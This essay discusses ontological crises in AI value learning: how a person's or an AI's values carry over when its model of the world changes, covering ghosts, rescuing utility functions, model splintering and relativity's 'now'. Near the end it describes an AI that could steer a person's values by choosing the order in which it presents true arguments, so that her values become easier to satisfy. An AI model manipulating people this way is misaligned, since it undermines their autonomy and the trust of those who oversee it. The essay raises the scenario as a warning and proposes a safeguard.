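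One reader doubted that many people are like this. Most of a woman's motives for protecting her family don't depend on ghosts, even if she says they do, so they should survive if she stops believing in them. That is a claim about human psychology, and people who have lost important beliefs provide some evidence.

### What people do when their ontology fails

Loss of religious faith is the obvious example. One contributor to Less Wrong, who applied the idea of an ontological crisis to people, thought losing faith was a mild crisis at most, because an ontology of gods, oneself, other people and inanimate matter changes little when the gods are removed. A critic replied that values could change much more than the ontology does. If a believer cares more about avoiding God's displeasure than about anything else, then when she loses her faith, the things she used to ignore become the only things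 that matter to her.

The contributor doubted that anyone really has such a ranking, because believers often break what they take to be God's commands. Anyone who did have it would keep obeying after losing her faith, since even a one-in-a-million chance that God exists would outweigh every other consideration. This suggests that most people who lose their faith rely on motives that were already influencing them.

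Doubt about a persisting self could be more disruptive, since a woman who saves for her retirement assumes that she will be the one to enjoy it. In the same discussion, someone who had tried meditation described the mind as a changing stream of sights, sounds and feelings that people mistake for a single thing. A sceptic replied that a rock is also a temporary collection of atoms, but that this doesn't mean there are no rocks. Another participant recalled being depressed for about two weeks after concluding that life had no point. He then decided that he cares about things because his genes and brain make him care, and found that this was enough. These are anecdotes, and people who recover may be more willing to tell their stories.

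The contributor thought physics raised a deeper problem, and illustrated it with a robot that collects spare change around the house. The robot's goal refers to coins, furniture and people. When a prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function can't take particles as inputs. The crash is at least safe, and LessWrong's *ontological crisis* describes an advanced AI that loses all ability to comprehend the world as safe for the same reason.

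People can learn physics without losing their values because they keep their everyday model of the world and add rules for when to use physics. A doctor can use chemistry to choose a better painkiller without deciding which patterns of particles count as pain.

### Solution or postponement?

Several people who replied to the contributor saw no crisis. One said that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made them hard to eat. Another said that applying morality wasn't a daily struggle. Asked when a fetus becomes able to feel pain, and whether animals can, he answered that the badness of a fetus's pain increases gradually during development, and that this caused him no trouble. But people disagree about how fast it increases, and they can't determine who is right from the everyday concept of pain.

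A more careful reply was that human values already apply to the physical world in the way the formula V(x) = U(c(x)) describes, where c maps a state of the world to a person's description of it. The contributor objected that c would have to work for every possible state of the world, and couldn't see what process would do that. The objection is fair, because c describes how a brain responds to situations it can perceive and understand, and c may give no answer, or an arbitrary one, for situations that no brain has dealt with.

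If a woman makes a thousand digital copies of herself before an election, the everyday concept of a person doesn't determine whether she and her copies get one vote or 1,001. It also doesn't determine how to count two minds that have merged. People tend to add rules to an old ontology, but this only postpones the problem. It has worked well for centuries because advances in physics have mostly given people new ways to get things they already understood. An advanced AI could soon make the problem unavoidable by creating situations that the old concepts don't cover.

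Another participant suggested that societies get through these changes partly because new generations replace old ones. On this hypothesis, children learn their values and ontology together, and both become harder to change with age. Older people add exceptions to the view they grew up with, while their children grow up with a new view and values that fit it. This would explain how a society can survive a crisis that its older members never resolve. It would also be a problem for anyone who wants an AI to preserve present values, because the next generation would replace the old values rather than translate them into the new ontology.

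### Four ways to treat a duty to the dead

To compare the possible responses, suppose the woman who honours her ancestors learns that there are no ghosts. She had promised her dying grandfather never to sell his orchard. She has been honest with her brother about money because lying would shame the ancestors, and she has refused to speak to the neighbours because the ancestors quarrelled with them.

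| Response | The orchard | Honesty with her brother | The feud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the value | Sells it if the price is good | Loses her stated reason for it | Ends it |
| Keep the practices | Keeps it | Continues | Continues |
| Reinterpret the object as what her ancestors wanted while alive | Keeps it, because her grandfather wanted that | Continues if they wanted it | Continues if they wanted it |
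| Revise nearby values | Weighs her promise against her living family's needs | Continues for her brother's sake | Ends it |

The formula at the start of this section implies that the value should be dropped if everything she says about ghosts belongs in g. But her stated reasons may be a poor guide to where her values belong. She also lights incense at the grave, and an observer can't easily tell whether she does it for the ghosts, to fit in with her neighbours, or because she likes incense. One of Demski's readers pointed out that since ghosts don't exist, something else must explain the habit, and part of that explanation may be something she values.

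Keeping all the practices of a woman who believed in ghosts protects her honesty but also preserves a pointless feud. Reinterpretation does better with the orchard, because her grandfather really did want her to keep it, but it lets the wishes of the dead override those of the living. Revising nearby values seems best here because it separates what she would have valued anyway from what the belief in ghosts distorted. It is also the hardest for an AI to carry out, because the AI must work out what she would have valued if she had never believed in ghosts.

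### Rescuing values and splitting concepts

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, a person who learns that something she values is made of something else should feel about the parts as she felt about the whole. His example is a species that values warmth for its own sake and then discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members could despair because the universe contains only moving particles, or they could conclude that heat exists and is made of moving particles, and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters.

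Yudkowsky considers both reactions logically consistent. A mind can lose all interest in warmth, or it can value moving particles as it used to value warmth, and neither kind of mind would want to become the other. A confused person can become either, and Yudkowsky appeals to her intuition that the second is more sensible. One test he suggests is to imagine what she would value if she had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told her to be upset about it.

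Ghosts differ from heat because they aren't made of anything. Yudkowsky's closest example is someone who believes goodness is whatever God wants and then decides there is no God. He prefers that she "rewind" to the feelings she had before she formed the theory and reconnect them to the world as it is, rather than find the nearest thing to God and obey that. The woman with the orchard could likewise return to her gratitude towards her grandfather and ask what it calls for if he is simply dead.

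Rewinding a value to the feelings behind it works only if those feelings came before the mistake. Yudkowsky imagines aliens with an inborn sense that their Hive Queen knows everything. They have no earlier feelings to return to, so they might settle for a queen who knows a lot. Rewinding can also discard too much. Arbital notes that belief in souls that God created equal seems to have helped people conclude that slavery was wrong. An AI that discarded every moral theory with a factual mistake in its history might therefore discard equal rights.

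Yudkowsky leaves open which theories to keep. He considers letting one person look at the results of each option and reject any that horrify her, but objects that ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little later people admire a glorious death in battle.

The philosopher David Lewis held that a term refers to whatever comes near enough to filling its role. On his view, "heat" refers to the motion of particles because that motion melts ice and spreads from hot things to cold ones. "Ghost" presumably refers to nothing, because nothing comes near enough to being a dead person who watches the living. The family's memories of the grandfather fill a small part of the role, since they influence how people behave, but memories can't be pleased. Lewis's view concerns what a word refers to, while Yudkowsky's rule concerns what to care about, so the woman could decide that the memories matter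 without believing that they are what she meant by "ghost". Arbital introduces its separate article on extrapolated volition with a similar question, whether to bring lemonade to someone who has asked for orange juice when there is none. The lemonade may be near enough, depending on why the person wanted juice.

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* offers a more mathematical approach. It starts from the idea that a person is always learning, so her model of the world is better understood as a loose outline than as a fixed theory. Each hypothesis she might come to believe has its own set of states and an interpretation map ι, which connects those states to the outline. If r gives the value of each state in the outline, then the value of a state s in the new hypothesis is

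r(ι(s))

De Blanc's method has to fit a map after the agent changes its model, but in this method every hypothesis already includes a map. The woman's outline might allow for any number of ghosts, including none. If it does, learning that there are none is an ordinary discovery. But the outline never changes, so this method can't handle a discovery that contradicts it.

A concept can also fail by splitting into several others, which some alignment researchers call "model splintering". This happens when an agent moves to a finer model, in which one old category corresponds to several new ones and the old goal doesn't specify which of them matter. Yudkowsky mentions a species that had treated the heat of a fire and the heat of a chili pepper as the same valuable thing. "Honour", for example, once covered both reputation and integrity, and a goal to promote honour doesn't determine what to do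 when they conflict.

The aim of research on splintering is to handle each change of model as it happens, rather than to find a morality that holds in every possible universe. For instance, nobody has to decide how to treat a species of willing slaves unless someone meets or creates one. When an AI detects that a concept has splintered, it can act cautiously or ask for help.

Asking helps only if people know the answer. Suppose a program learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, and then sees a white cat. People know it is a cat, so the program needs more labels. But when "honour" splits, people may not know which part they care about, and more labels would only record their confusion. One commenter warned that no measure of uncertainty will detect every dangerous case in advance.

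### Who decides on the translation?

Demski thinks the person who holds the value should decide what happens to it, by her own standards for improving a concept. His example is depression. People usually treat it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a group of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose people can't understand the psychologists' view, and an AI has no single variable for depression. The AI shouldn't try to convince them that depression has been cured, and it would do worse if it used their cruder model.

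Translation might help, but Demski sees two problems with making it the goal. There may be no good translation, in which case he would want the AI to fail gracefully rather than use the least bad one. People also have no particular reason to want a translation for its own sake. They want the AI's judgements to follow what they care about, and they decide what counts as following it. They might conclude that "depression" was never a useful concept and agree to drop it. Similarly, an AI should apply Yudkowsky's rule or Lewis's to the woman's ancestors only if she would endorse the rule on reflection.

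A defender of translation replied that a general method could probably match most concepts and report an error when there is no match, so people's own standards would be needed only for the errors. Values about ghosts would still require those standards, because the method would find no match for ghosts.

Reflection also needs a procedure, and Demski lists several that researchers have proposed for improving on a person's unaided judgement. In one, the person consults helpers, who can consult helpers of their own. In another, AIs debate and the person judges. Debate seems most promising if, as Stuart Armstrong hypothesizes, for every terrible outcome there is some objection that a person could understand and that would lead them to reject the outcome. But two procedures could both avoid terrible outcomes and still give different answers about the orchard.

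### When reflection gives more than one answer

*Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, describes a case its author didn't know how to resolve. A programmer who assumes Newton's physics, in which "now" means the same thing everywhere, gives an AI the view that only people who exist now matter morally. He dies before he can correct the AI. The AI then has to make decisions about people in distant galaxies using relativity, in which observers moving relative to each other disagree about what is happening now.

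For an observer moving at speed v towards a place at distance d, the moment there that counts as "now" shifts by about

v · d / c²

where c is the speed of light. A computer on Earth's equator moves at about 465 metres per second as the planet turns. For a galaxy 100 million light years away in the plane of the equator, the shift is about 155 years in one direction and, twelve hours later, 155 years in the other. People born there during those 310 years would start to matter and stop mattering every day.

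The post considers several remedies. The AI could choose a standard frame of reference, much as clocks on Earth follow a standard time. It could count only people whose births it could in principle have observed, or everyone whose birth it can no longer affect. Or it could give up the view, either because it decides morality rules the view out or because the view no longer serves the programmer's purposes. None is clearly wrong, but all seem odd. The reviewer's outline wouldn't help either if it included "now", because relativity has no universal present for ι to map onto "now".

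Two people who held the programmer's view could reflect carefully and endorse different translations. One may have held it because people nobody could have observed don't seem real to him, and the other because he cares only about people whose existence is already beyond his control. An AI that served both would need some way other than their endorsement to settle the conflict.

The order in which a person learns things can also change her answer. Suppose the woman first learns that there are no ghosts, concludes that her promise binds her to nobody, and sells the orchard. Later she hears that people should keep promises to the dead so that the living can trust that others will respect their wishes. She finds this argument weak because the promise now means little to her. If she had heard it first, she might have accepted it and kept the orchard even after learning that there are no ghosts.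 In both cases she could have no wish to change the result, like Yudkowsky's two consistent minds.

Demski warns that an AI whose goal is to satisfy human values has an incentive to make those values easier to satisfy. The woman's values would be easier to satisfy if she had no duties to the dead, and the AI could lead her to give up those duties without lying, by choosing which truths about ghosts to tell her first.

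As a partial safeguard, the AI could predict her verdict under many orders of the arguments and rely only on conclusions that rarely change. Ten arguments can come in more than 3.6 million orders, so it could check only a sample. If she would stay honest with her brother and end the feud in nearly all the orders it checks, her endorsement settles those questions. If her verdict on the orchard depends on the order, the AI could tell her so and leave the decision to her. Keeping the orchard for now would leave both options open, unless the family is in debt and the only buyer's offer is about to expire.
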